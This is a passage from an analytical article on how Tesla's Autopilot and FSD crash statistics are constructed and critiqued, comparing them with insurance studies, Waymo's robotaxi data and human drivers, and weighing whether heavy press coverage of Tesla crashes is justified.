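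Tesla estimates parts of this "US average" from its own cars. Federal crash data don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's records, so the company uses the ratio from its manually driven cars. These have about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, and Tesla assumes the same ratio for all cars. It also estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet. Tesla calls its cars a "reasonably representative approximation" because there are over three million of them, in every state. But a large fleet can still have unusual drivers, and these estimates don't measure other makes' rates of highway or minor collisions.

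### How road type can make a system look safer

Highways have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so cars crash less often per mile there than in cities. Autopilot works mainly on highways, and owners use FSD there more than elsewhere. Comparing the crash rate for all assisted miles with the rate for all other miles therefore partly compares highways with city streets.

Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles in cities, whether or not assistance is on. The system makes no difference at all in this invented example:

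| | Highway miles | City miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance on | 9 million | 1 million | 9 + 3 = 12 | 833,000 |
| Assistance off | 3 million | 7 million | 3 + 21 = 24 | 417,000 |

Drivers used the system on easier roads, so the last column does not show that the system halved the crash rate.

A change in the mix of roads can also make a system look worse over time. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in the following October's, and that miles between collisions fell. With the invented rates above, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%. The newsletter also counts 414 off-highway crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160%. NHTSA's looser reporting rules can't have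 caused that increase, because both the old and new versions required airbag crashes to be reported. But owners also drove more assisted miles, so the rising count alone doesn't establish the headline claim that FSD has become "less safe than humans".

Tesla's newer report gives separate figures for highways and other roads, which removes much of the problem but not all of it, because a rural state highway can be far more dangerous than an interstate. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicles, cites Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate on state highways with ordinary junctions was 6.5 times the rate on the state's turnpike. Tesla doesn't define "highway" precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether its highway figures include such roads.

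### Goodall's work on the older figures

The best-known attempt to correct for road type is *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, by the transportation researcher Noah Goodall. He started from Tesla's figures for mid-2018 to early 2021, in which Teslas on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. He then used studies of everyday driving to estimate where people use systems like Autopilot. Adjusting for road type removed most of the gap, and adjusting for drivers' ages as well removed the rest. Age matters because teenagers and very old drivers crash more per mile than middle-aged ones, and Tesla's customers probably weren't representative of American drivers.

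His adjustments relied on other people's driving data, so the result is an estimate. It shows that road type and driver age could account for all of the safety benefit Tesla claimed for Autopilot, but it doesn't prove that Autopilot had no benefit.

In January 2023 Tesla revised all its earlier reports, saying it had found duplicate crashes, faulty mileage records and events in which no airbag or other restraint had gone off. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old and new versions. The Autopilot figures changed by an average of 3.6%, while the figures for driving without Autopilot changed much more.

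Before the revision, Tesla had listed two kinds of unassisted driving, with active safety features on and with them off. Afterwards it combined them. A combined rate has to lie between the two rates that go into it, but in 8 of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check, it was higher than both. Reclassified crashes probably explain some of this. In the first quarter of 2020 the combined figure did lie in between, which made it possible to work out how much of the driving fell into each group. The rates are crashes per 100 million miles:

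share of miles with safety features on = (61.3 − 64.1) ÷ (44.1 − 64.1) = 14%

By this calculation, Tesla owners drove about six times as far with safety features off as with them on, which is very hard to believe. Teslas turn automatic emergency braking back on at the start of every drive, and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an insurance research group, found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of the cars it checked at dealers' service departments.

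The change made Autopilot look better. In the original figures for those 11 quarters, Teslas driven manually with safety features on crashed 1.8 times as often as Teslas on Autopilot. In the revised figures, the new "not using Autopilot" group crashed 2.6 times as often. Goodall suggested that Tesla might have left out some of the data on cars with active safety features running, or classified them by an unexplained rule. He couldn't tell which from the published figures and drew no conclusion about Autopilot's safety.

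### Critiques of the newer reports

Koopman and Reuters both examined the newer method in detail. Most of the problems they found affect the comparison with the US average more than the comparison with other Teslas:

| Feature of the method | Effect against the US average | Effect against manually driven Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes for Teslas, tow-away crashes for the average | Inflates the benefit, perhaps threefold | None, since both groups use airbag crashes |
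| Teslas average 4.1 years old, US vehicles 12.8 | Inflates the benefit | Small if the cars are of similar age |
| Drivers choose when to switch FSD on | Probably inflates the benefit | Probably inflates the benefit |
| Crashes more than five seconds after FSD switches off don't count as FSD crashes | Inflates the benefit | Inflates it twice, if those crashes count as manual driving instead |
| Some wrecked cars can't transmit data | Inflates the benefit | Unknown |
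| People don't report every crash to the police | Understates the benefit | None |

The first row matters most. Many crashes that leave a car undrivable don't set off an airbag, so Tesla was comparing severe crashes in its own cars with a broader group of crashes in everyone else's. Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, to redo the calculation with airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla claimed at the time that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with FSD or Autopilot on. Benedetti got about three times, and he warned that other flaws remained. If the same correction applies to Tesla's current claim of nine times, that figure would also fall to about three.

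Tesla defends its choice by saying that the tow-away data match its own threshold better than the main federal sample of police-reported crashes, about 72% of which involve only property damage. That is a good reason to reject the larger sample. But the tow-away data also record whether airbags went off, so Tesla could have made a closer match.

Correcting for car age would reduce the benefit further. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of 2015 to 2023 Mazdas in which bundles of features such as automatic braking cut crashes, and updated versions worked better. The average car is more than 12 years old and has few or none of these features, so a new Mazda would also compare well with it.

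For this reason Koopman prefers to compare FSD with other Teslas. In the November 2025 report, FSD covered 8.9 million highway miles per major collision, against 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features and 1.5 million for the US average. The benefit is 5.9 times by one comparison and 1.8 times by the other:

8.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 5.9

8.9 ÷ 5 ≈ 1.8

Tesla calls the comparison within its fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, though it has advertised the larger number. Cutting major collisions by nearly half would still be a great success, but the comparison doesn't establish that FSD does this, because drivers decide when to use it. They may switch it off in fog, at a confusing junction or whenever it makes them nervous, and the most dangerous miles then count as manual driving. A supervising driver also prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.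 Koopman concluded that a proper comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

One of his objections is weaker. He treated Tesla's threefold difference between highways and other roads as contradicting federal figures that show a death rate 1.92 times as high in rural areas as in urban ones. Both can be right, because Tesla's figure is about crashes and the federal one is about deaths. City streets have many slow collisions, while rural roads have fewer crashes but more deaths.

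Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labeled video from customers' cars to train FSD. They described cars that failed to stop for school buses, hit animals without braking and nearly struck children. Seven said they wouldn't trust the system to drive them. Reuters did not see the videos, but several of the employees independently described the same failures. People who watched such footage every day also know more about how FSD fails than most journalists do.

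But their testimony has the same limits as a news archive. Tesla assigned them clips for training, often because something had gone wrong, and they did not see a representative sample of uneventful drives. They can establish that FSD makes certain mistakes, but not how many it makes per million miles.

### Whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes at all

Insurance researchers count all crashes of cars that have a driver-assistance system, whether or not it was on, so that drivers' choice to use it on easier miles doesn't skew the results. If the system prevents crashes, those cars should have fewer crashes overall than cars without it.

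IIHS (2024) found little sign that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. Its sister organization, HLDI, found that among 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues, insurance claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, did no better. Among 2013 to 2017 BMWs and Minis, these claims were 13% lower for cars with warnings and braking, and 25% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. BMW's Level 2 system brought no further reduction that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

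Slow collisions in car parks make up a large share of insurance claims, and they could hide a benefit on highways. So Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police records from 17 states to study only the kinds of crash these systems might prevent. At first, ProPILOT seemed to help. Rogues that had it ran into the vehicle in front 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% less often for those with only warnings and automatic braking.

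But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use ProPILOT and its steering often doesn't work. It was greatest in the dark. Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights, because Nissan sold the two in the same expensive packages. Better headlights alone can reduce crashes at night, so she didn't attribute the difference to ProPILOT.

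IIHS concluded that Level 2 assistance is a convenience feature, like heated seats. It tested no Teslas, and the cars were between five and eleven years old, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from FSD, which does far more than ProPILOT did. The method also dilutes any effect because it includes miles that people drove with the system off. But the result suggests that anyone who claims a large benefit should have to show that it comes from the assistance rather than from automatic braking, headlights or the choice of road, which could produce the same figures.

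### Teslas and other makes

In November 2024 the car-search website iSeeCars ranked brands by how often their cars were in crashes that killed occupants. The ranking used federal records of fatal crashes and covered cars from model years 2018 to 2022. Tesla had the highest rate, at 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles. Kia's rate was 5.5, and the average for all brands was 2.8. The Tesla Model Y had a rate of 10.6, among the highest of any model.

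Deaths are well recorded, but no public agency records how far each brand's cars travel, so iSeeCars estimated the distance from its own data on more than 8 million cars. Tesla objected to the estimate, and the ranking is very sensitive to it. If Teslas had driven twice as far as iSeeCars thought, their rate would have been 2.8, equal to the average. An error that large would be less surprising for the Model Y than for an established Honda, because the Model Y had been on sale for less than three years at the end of 2022 and few owners had yet sold theirs.

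The ranking also helps explain why both sides can quote impressive statistics. Tesla's 5.6 per billion miles is 0.56 per 100 million, about half the national death rate. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the national rate includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, but recent cars of almost every make do much better than the national average. A brand could have twice as many fatal crashes per mile as its competitors and still advertise that its cars were twice as safe as the national average.

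Teslas do much better in crash tests. The Model 3 and Model Y have received NHTSA's top five-star rating, and IIHS has given the Model Y its highest award more than once. A crash test measures how well a car protects people in a collision of a fixed type and speed, not how often the car crashes or how fast it is going when it does. Most of the cars near the top of the list of death rates had done well in such tests, so Karl Brauer, an analyst at iSeeCars, thought drivers' behavior and driving conditions explained the high rates.

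Insurance data include those crashes but have other gaps. HLDI publishes losses by model, and Koopman describes Tesla's record on injury and medical claims as "lackluster", meaning no better than an ordinary car's. HLDI counts claims per insured car, so a car that is driven more miles will tend to have more claims. Claims for damage to the car itself also depend on repair costs, which are a poor measure of safety. Injury claims are more useful, because insurers should be paying for noticeably fewer injuries if Teslas were several times safer than comparable cars.

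LendingTree, a site where people compare insurance quotes, found in 2023 that Tesla drivers had more accidents than drivers of any other brand, about 24 per 1,000 drivers. It measured accidents per driver rather than per mile, and people looking for a new quote may include many whose premiums recently rose after a crash. Neither this ranking nor the one from iSeeCars separated assisted from unaided driving, so they can't show whether Autopilot or FSD contributed to the results.

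Nobody can tell from present data whether Tesla's system or General Motors' Super Cruise is safer. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA, but calculating crash rates would require each company's mileage. According to Koopman, General Motors has claimed that drivers covered 700 million miles with Super Cruise without causing a crash. That figure leaves out crashes that other people caused, while Tesla's includes them, and Super Cruise works only on certain roads.

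### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo has much the best evidence of any company in this section. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It publishes crash rates per million miles beside estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and the serious crashes show the largest differences (Waymo gives the figures):

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
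|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's method addresses several of the problems in Tesla's report. It compares the same kind of crash for its own cars and for human drivers. It leaves freeway driving out of the human figures and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags, although doing so would have made its cars look even better. It also lists the federal report numbers so other researchers can check its counts.

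The company chose the method, so independent confirmation matters, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides some. The institute read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% fewer.

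Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis drive so cautiously that other drivers run into them more.

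There is far less data on Tesla's robotaxis. The first estimates of their crash rate covered cars that still had a safety monitor on board. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor collision about once every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' rate four times as high. The comparison is a fair reply to Tesla's marketing, but the fourfold difference is not a reliable measurement, because the 14 crashes were reported under federal rules that don't use Tesla's definition of a minor collision, and Tesla based the human figure partly on data from its own customers' cars.

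In July, six months after the first cars began driving without monitors, Tesla told investors that the fleet had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The federal reports list three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

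The number of driverless crashes then rose, but the crash rate fell if the mileage figures for July and September are comparable. Motorhead found nine crashes in August and six in September, and wrote that robotaxi crashes had "surged". By the end of September, the cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, about five times the July total. They had crashed once every 42,000 to 63,000 miles up to Tesla's July announcement, depending on how many of that month's crashes came before it, and roughly once every 90,000 to 110,000 miles since then.

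How the fleet compares with human drivers depends on how many of its 24 driverless crashes a person would have reported to the police. If all 24 count, the fleet has 12 crashes per million miles, three times the human rate that IIHS used. If only 22% count, as in the IIHS study, the rate is about 2.6, which is better than human drivers but worse than Waymo. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because companies stopped having to report the most trivial contacts in 2025. Someone could settle this by reading the descriptions of the 24 crashes, as IIHS did for other companies.

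Injuries allow a cleaner comparison, but the newsletter mentions only one driverless crash with an injury. One in nearly 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 3 per million miles. Waymo's estimate for human drivers in Austin is 3.25, so Tesla's cars may already injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. With a second injury, the top of the range would have exceeded the human figure. The two figures also cover different streets, because Tesla's cars stay on the easier ones and Waymo's estimate reflects the streets that Waymo uses.

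According to the reports, a remote operator was steering the car in five of the fleet's 43 crashes since July 2025, usually after the software had stopped and couldn't continue. Tesla marked its system as "verified engaged" in all five. These crashes belong in the service's safety record, but they shouldn't be counted as crashes that happened while the software was driving.

None of these Waymo figures is evidence for the safety of FSD (Supervised). Waymo's cars use different sensors and have no driver to supervise them, and even Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of customers' software. A Waymo car has a crash that sets off its own airbags about once every 20 million miles in city traffic, while FSD owners in North America have a major collision about once every 5 million miles on all roads. The definitions differ a little, but FSD has the advantages of highway driving and a human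 supervisor.

### What a fair comparison would need

The data show that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on similar streets, and that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes in cars of several makes. They also show that Teslas, like other recent cars, crash less than the average American car, which is older. There is no comparable evidence that FSD or Autopilot makes a Tesla safer or more dangerous than the same Tesla with only its active safety features on. It is also unclear whether Teslas kill more of their occupants than similar cars from other makers.

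People have driven enough miles with assisted driving to measure its effect on deaths, but too little of the data has been published. In the example of 5 billion miles a year, a system that halved the death rate would result in about 30 deaths, and one that had no effect on the death rate would result in about 60. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so researchers could tell the two systems apart with a single year of complete data. Tesla's owners have already driven more than 5 billion miles with FSD.

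Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 to collect most of the missing data. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), called for every company to disclose its mileage, number of vehicles, road types, driving conditions and crash severity, along with the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA had recently described its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects that was never meant for ranking companies. That description is correct, but the senators complained that nobody else collects the data for a ranking either.

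Even with mileage broken down by road type, comparisons could be skewed by drivers who switch the system off when the road gets difficult. Because Tesla now sells monthly subscriptions, researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the same owners' crashes in months with and without a subscription, including crashes with FSD off. The driver and car would be the same, and using FSD only on easy miles wouldn't skew the result because every mile would count. Researchers would need to allow for people who subscribe just before a long highway trip. A better test would be for Tesla to offer free trials to randomly chosen owners and compare the crashes of everyone who got the offer with those of everyone who didn't.

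Tesla's robotaxis have driven too few miles to show how often they have fatal crashes. The national rate is about one death per 91 million miles. At that rate, 2 million miles would produce about 0.02 deaths, so a fleet that drove that far without killing anyone would have shown nothing about its risk of fatal crashes. Until Tesla's fleet has driven much further, injuries and airbag deployments are the most severe outcomes we can learn from. A fair comparison would count them on the same streets, by the same definitions, for Tesla, Waymo and human drivers.

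## Whether the extra attention is justified

The number of deaths can't justify the extra coverage. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of crashes in which it suspected a Tesla was using driver assistance. About two dozen people died in those crashes, according to The Straits Times. Nearly 400,000 people died on American roads over roughly the same period. A newspaper that divided its space in proportion to deaths would run about one story on these crashes for every 16,000 on other road deaths.

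Editors could instead focus on crashes that people can learn from, or that might lead them to change something. The results would be quite different for an air crash than for a drunk-driving death.

### An air crash and a drunk driver

Airliners kill far fewer people than cars, but few people would want air crashes covered only in proportion to their deaths. Every other aircraft of the same model may have the same fault, so investigators work out what went wrong, and airlines change their equipment or training. Jack Stilgoe, a British researcher who studies how societies govern new technology, thinks this practice is one reason flying has become so safe. In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he notes that in 2017, for the first time in the jet age, nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash.

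A newspaper can reasonably skip most individual drunk-driving deaths, because everyone knows why they happened and readers would learn almost nothing from them. Jalopnik's *It's Not Vehicular Manslaughter If You Criticize Elon Musk's Self-Driving Cars*, from October 2016, defended leaving out most road deaths on these grounds. Newspapers still have good reason to report on drunk driving as a whole, because alcohol plays a part in about three in ten American road deaths and governments know measures that help, such as roadside checks and ignition locks that test a driver's breath.

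Air crashes are an imperfect comparison, because investigations made flying safer, and the NTSB investigates airline crashes whether or not newspapers are interested. News reports are a poor substitute for these investigations. The AI Incident Database was modelled on aviation's shared records but relies mainly on press articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied its 962 incidents, at least 41 of which were Tesla crashes. The paper accepted earlier criticism that press articles rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to avoid repeating a mistake. Crash coverage therefore has to be justified mostly by what it leads regulators, companies and drivers to do.

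### Musk's argument that coverage kills

Musk believes the extra attention leads people to avoid a safer technology. On 19 October 2016, after he announced Tesla's self-driving hardware, a reporter asked whether the company would accept liability for crashes of fully autonomous cars, as Volvo had offered to. Musk said that was up to the owner's insurance unless the design was at fault. He then called the coverage of Autopilot crashes "quite disturbing" when 1.2 million people a year die in "manual crashes", according to the transcript in Carmichael's Inverse article *Elon Musk*. He told the reporters that if a negative article means that "you effectively dissuade people from using an autonomous vehicle, you're killing people". The Independent published the same passage.

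He returned to the subject on an earnings call in May 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported, about a week before the crash in South Jordan. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology kills fewer people than human drivers do.
2. Negative coverage puts people off using it.
3. So negative coverage costs lives.

Musk can't assume that the technology saves lives, because that is the point in dispute. He also spoke of "an autonomous vehicle" when the coverage was about Autopilot, a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise. Waymo's record now supports the claim that its driverless cars save lives, but nobody has comparable evidence for Autopilot or FSD (Supervised).

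Musk did have a calculation in mind. In July 2016 he told the editor of Fortune to "do the bloody math", in an exchange quoted by Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*. Musk said that Autopilot, if everyone had it, would save about half a million of the more than one million people who die in car crashes each year. The figure probably comes from Tesla's statement on the Williston crash, which compared one death in 130 million Autopilot miles with one in every 60 million miles worldwide:

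1 million × (1 − 60 ÷ 130) ≈ 540,000 lives

One death is far too few to estimate Autopilot's death rate. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one death per 23 million miles and one per 5 billion. Autopilot's miles were also driven mostly on highways, in new, expensive cars.

Musk gave no evidence that coverage discourages people from using Autopilot. Public opinion shifted in polls after the first deaths of 2018, but there is little sign that stories about smaller crashes affect it. FSD (Supervised) reached 1.7 million paying users after a decade of such stories, though it might have had more without them. But coverage can also change how people use a Level 2 system. An owner who has read that Autopilot missed a crossing truck may watch the road more carefully, which would save lives.

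Carmichael offered a better version of the argument. Someone who reads about a real fault may go on distrusting the cars after the company has fixed it, so even an accurate article can eventually do harm. That is a good reason for newspapers to report fixes as prominently as faults, but not to leave out the faults.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because coverage may also get faults fixed. Take again the invented system that halves a death rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, so that 30 people die in 5 billion miles a year. Suppose that coverage persuades its users to drive a tenth of those miles without it:

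deaths with coverage = (4,500 million × 0.6 per 100 million) + (500 million × 1.2 per 100 million) = 27 + 6 = 33

In this example, coverage leads to three more deaths a year, 27 instead of 24. But if it also prompts a fix that makes the system 11% safer, deaths fall back to 24, and with any larger improvement coverage saves lives overall.

Jalopnik replied to Musk in a similar way in 2016. It expected automated driving to save lives overall but also to kill some people in new ways, and argued that developers must do everything possible to prevent those new deaths, even if total deaths fall. Reporting on the Williston crash meant asking whether Joshua Brown would have lived if Autopilot had worked differently.

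### Reasons for heavy coverage

A software fault can affect millions of cars. If FSD fails to detect that glare has blinded its cameras, the same thing could happen in any of the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's investigation, whereas a drunk driver who misjudges a bend doesn't make other drivers more dangerous. One update could also fix all of those cars. So a crash that involved the software can lead to much more prevention than a drunk-driving death.

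Other road users also never agreed to the risk. Stilgoe uses the sociologist Brian Wynne's idea that a new technology is a real-time experiment on society whose results nobody can fully predict. George McGee chose to drive a Tesla with Autopilot, but Naibel Benavides Leon had no say in it. His car killed her as she stood beside a parked SUV. Nobody agrees to share the road with drunk drivers either, so lack of consent can't by itself justify more coverage of Teslas. But drunk driving is already a crime, while governments are still deciding what carmakers may try out on public roads, and voters need to know how the trials are going.

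Tesla also holds most of the evidence. In July 2026 NHTSA asked the company for its monthly mileage since July 2024 with FSD, with Autopilot and with manual driving (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Outsiders need these figures to calculate crash rates. NHTSA also asked for crash videos, data logs and internal messages.

Even the regulator can't be sure it has a record of every crash. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA also suspects Tesla's way of labeling data led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility. Local reporters and police provide a record that doesn't depend on Tesla, though they often can't tell whether the driver-assistance system was engaged.

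### What institutions learned from the Florida crash

Stilgoe studied what each institution learned from the Williston crash. The public did not hear about the crash until 30 June 2016, almost eight weeks later, when Tesla published a blog post.

The Florida police blamed the truck driver for failing to yield, which they could do without knowing anything about Autopilot. NHTSA demanded a lot of data from Tesla but assessed Autopilot as a collection of ordinary parts. It noted that Tesla had designed the automatic brakes for rear-end collisions, so they weren't expected to react to a truck crossing the car's path. It accepted Tesla's research on whether drivers misunderstood the system, and mainly recommended that drivers read their manuals. Stilgoe thought the agency had missed an opportunity and might have judged the case differently if the car had killed a pedestrian.

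The NTSB learned more. It criticized a design that let Brown stop paying attention, and recommended that manufacturers share data so that each wouldn't have to learn the same lessons separately. But even with help from a Tesla engineer, its investigators could establish from the data only that the car hadn't detected the truck, not why.

Tesla publicly treated the crash as exceptional, and its head of Autopilot called human complacency a "serious but separate issue". Within months, though, the company changed Autopilot to require drivers to put their hands on the wheel more often and to lock out those who ignored its warnings. It also made the system rely more on radar, which detects a white truck against a white sky better than a camera does.

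Tesla learned from the crash, but it alone decided what the lessons were. Stilgoe calls this the "privatization of learning". When Consumer Reports asked for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it relied on "real-world data, not speculation by media", though nobody outside the company could check the data. Tesla's report to California on its automated test cars in 2016 covered 550 miles, while Tesla said customers had by then driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot.

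Later events support Stilgoe's concern. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar, the sensor it had relied on more heavily after Brown's death. NHTSA is now investigating crashes in which the cameras failed in glare or dust, and in its July letter the agency asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title doesn't establish what the document argues, but it suggests that people inside Tesla were discussing radar's value while the public had no access to the evidence.

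Stilgoe doesn't try to measure what newspapers contributed to any of this. Their coverage can't have prompted NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, because the agency had already opened it when Tesla announced the crash.

### How far coverage drove the official response

The press probably has the most influence on special crash investigations. Three days after the Katy crash, NHTSA announced that it was investigating, while Tesla still had two days left to file its mandatory report. The agency may have heard from the police or from Tesla, but by then the crash was national news. Newspapers probably didn't prompt all of the nearly 50 investigations, and there is no public count of how many they did.

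In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads, to make Autopilot do more to keep drivers attentive. The recall followed a defect investigation that NHTSA had opened in August 2021 over 11 crashes at emergency scenes. One was a collision with a Michigan police car, and CleanTechnica had criticized the coverage of that crash in the spring. Most of the 11 happened before NHTSA began requiring crash reports in mid-2021, so the agency must have learned of them in other ways, perhaps partly from news stories. But it went on to review more than 900 crashes before the recall, far more than newspapers had covered in any detail. In April 2024 it began investigating whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

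Mandatory crash reports prompted the inquiry that now covers 3.2 million cars with FSD, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Newspapers had no visible part in starting it. The agency began in October 2024 with four reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The agency is also examining six more crashes, all listed with mandatory report numbers in NHTSA (2026). In August it gave Tesla extra time to answer some of its questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

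Mandatory reporting may also have sped up a correction. Tesla began work on a software update for poor visibility the day after it reported the fatal crash, though the same internal review could have led to both the report and the update. Tesla estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations by 2.88 million cars with FSD gives the clearest measure of the media's share. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) names media reports among the things that prompted it and counts the allegations from each source:

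| Alleged behavior | Owners' complaints | Mandatory crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandling a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or turning into oncoming lanes | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight or turning from the wrong lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints appear in more than one row. Four of the 58 entries (7%) came from media reports. The press may have had more influence than that, because some owners may have complained after reading about similar incidents.

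Public attention can also lead investigators to look for a fault that isn't there. In December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. Lee-Jones's *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (2026) reports that the agency found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed. Two months earlier the agency had begun reviewing another petition, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media reports as supporting evidence. It is too early to know whether that complaint has more substance.

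News coverage probably mattered more before 2021, when NHTSA did not yet receive regular crash reports. Official data now matter more for defect investigations, and reporters often use those data themselves, as Hill and Parkinson did.

### What gets less attention

Reporters who spend a day on a minor Tesla crash have less time for other stories, probably including ones about other carmakers' driver-assistance systems. Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash from social media after two weeks, and a reporter who had asked about driver assistance on the first day might have uncovered it sooner. The study of recall coverage found suggestive evidence that deaths are higher when newspapers write less about a manufacturer's recalls, so neglecting other makes could do harm.

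Research that relies on news reports has the same imbalance. Richards and colleagues warn that their database favors surprising or controversial incidents. Anyone who used its Tesla crashes to compare carmakers would partly be measuring what editors find interesting.

Ordinary causes of death also get less attention, and Stilgoe partly agrees with Musk about this. He thinks the public worries far too little about conventional cars, and he believes phones almost certainly caused the rise in American road deaths in 2015 and 2016. He recommends looking at Vision Zero, a Swedish strategy in which carmakers, road designers and lawmakers share responsibility with drivers for preventing deaths. Jalopnik suggested in 2018 that Musk could campaign for a bigger budget for federal safety regulators instead of asking reporters to look elsewhere.

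Newspapers could make room for these subjects by skipping minor Tesla crashes with no sign that Autopilot was engaged. The South Jordan crash would still have deserved a story once the driver said Autopilot was on, but the story didn't need to be on the front page.
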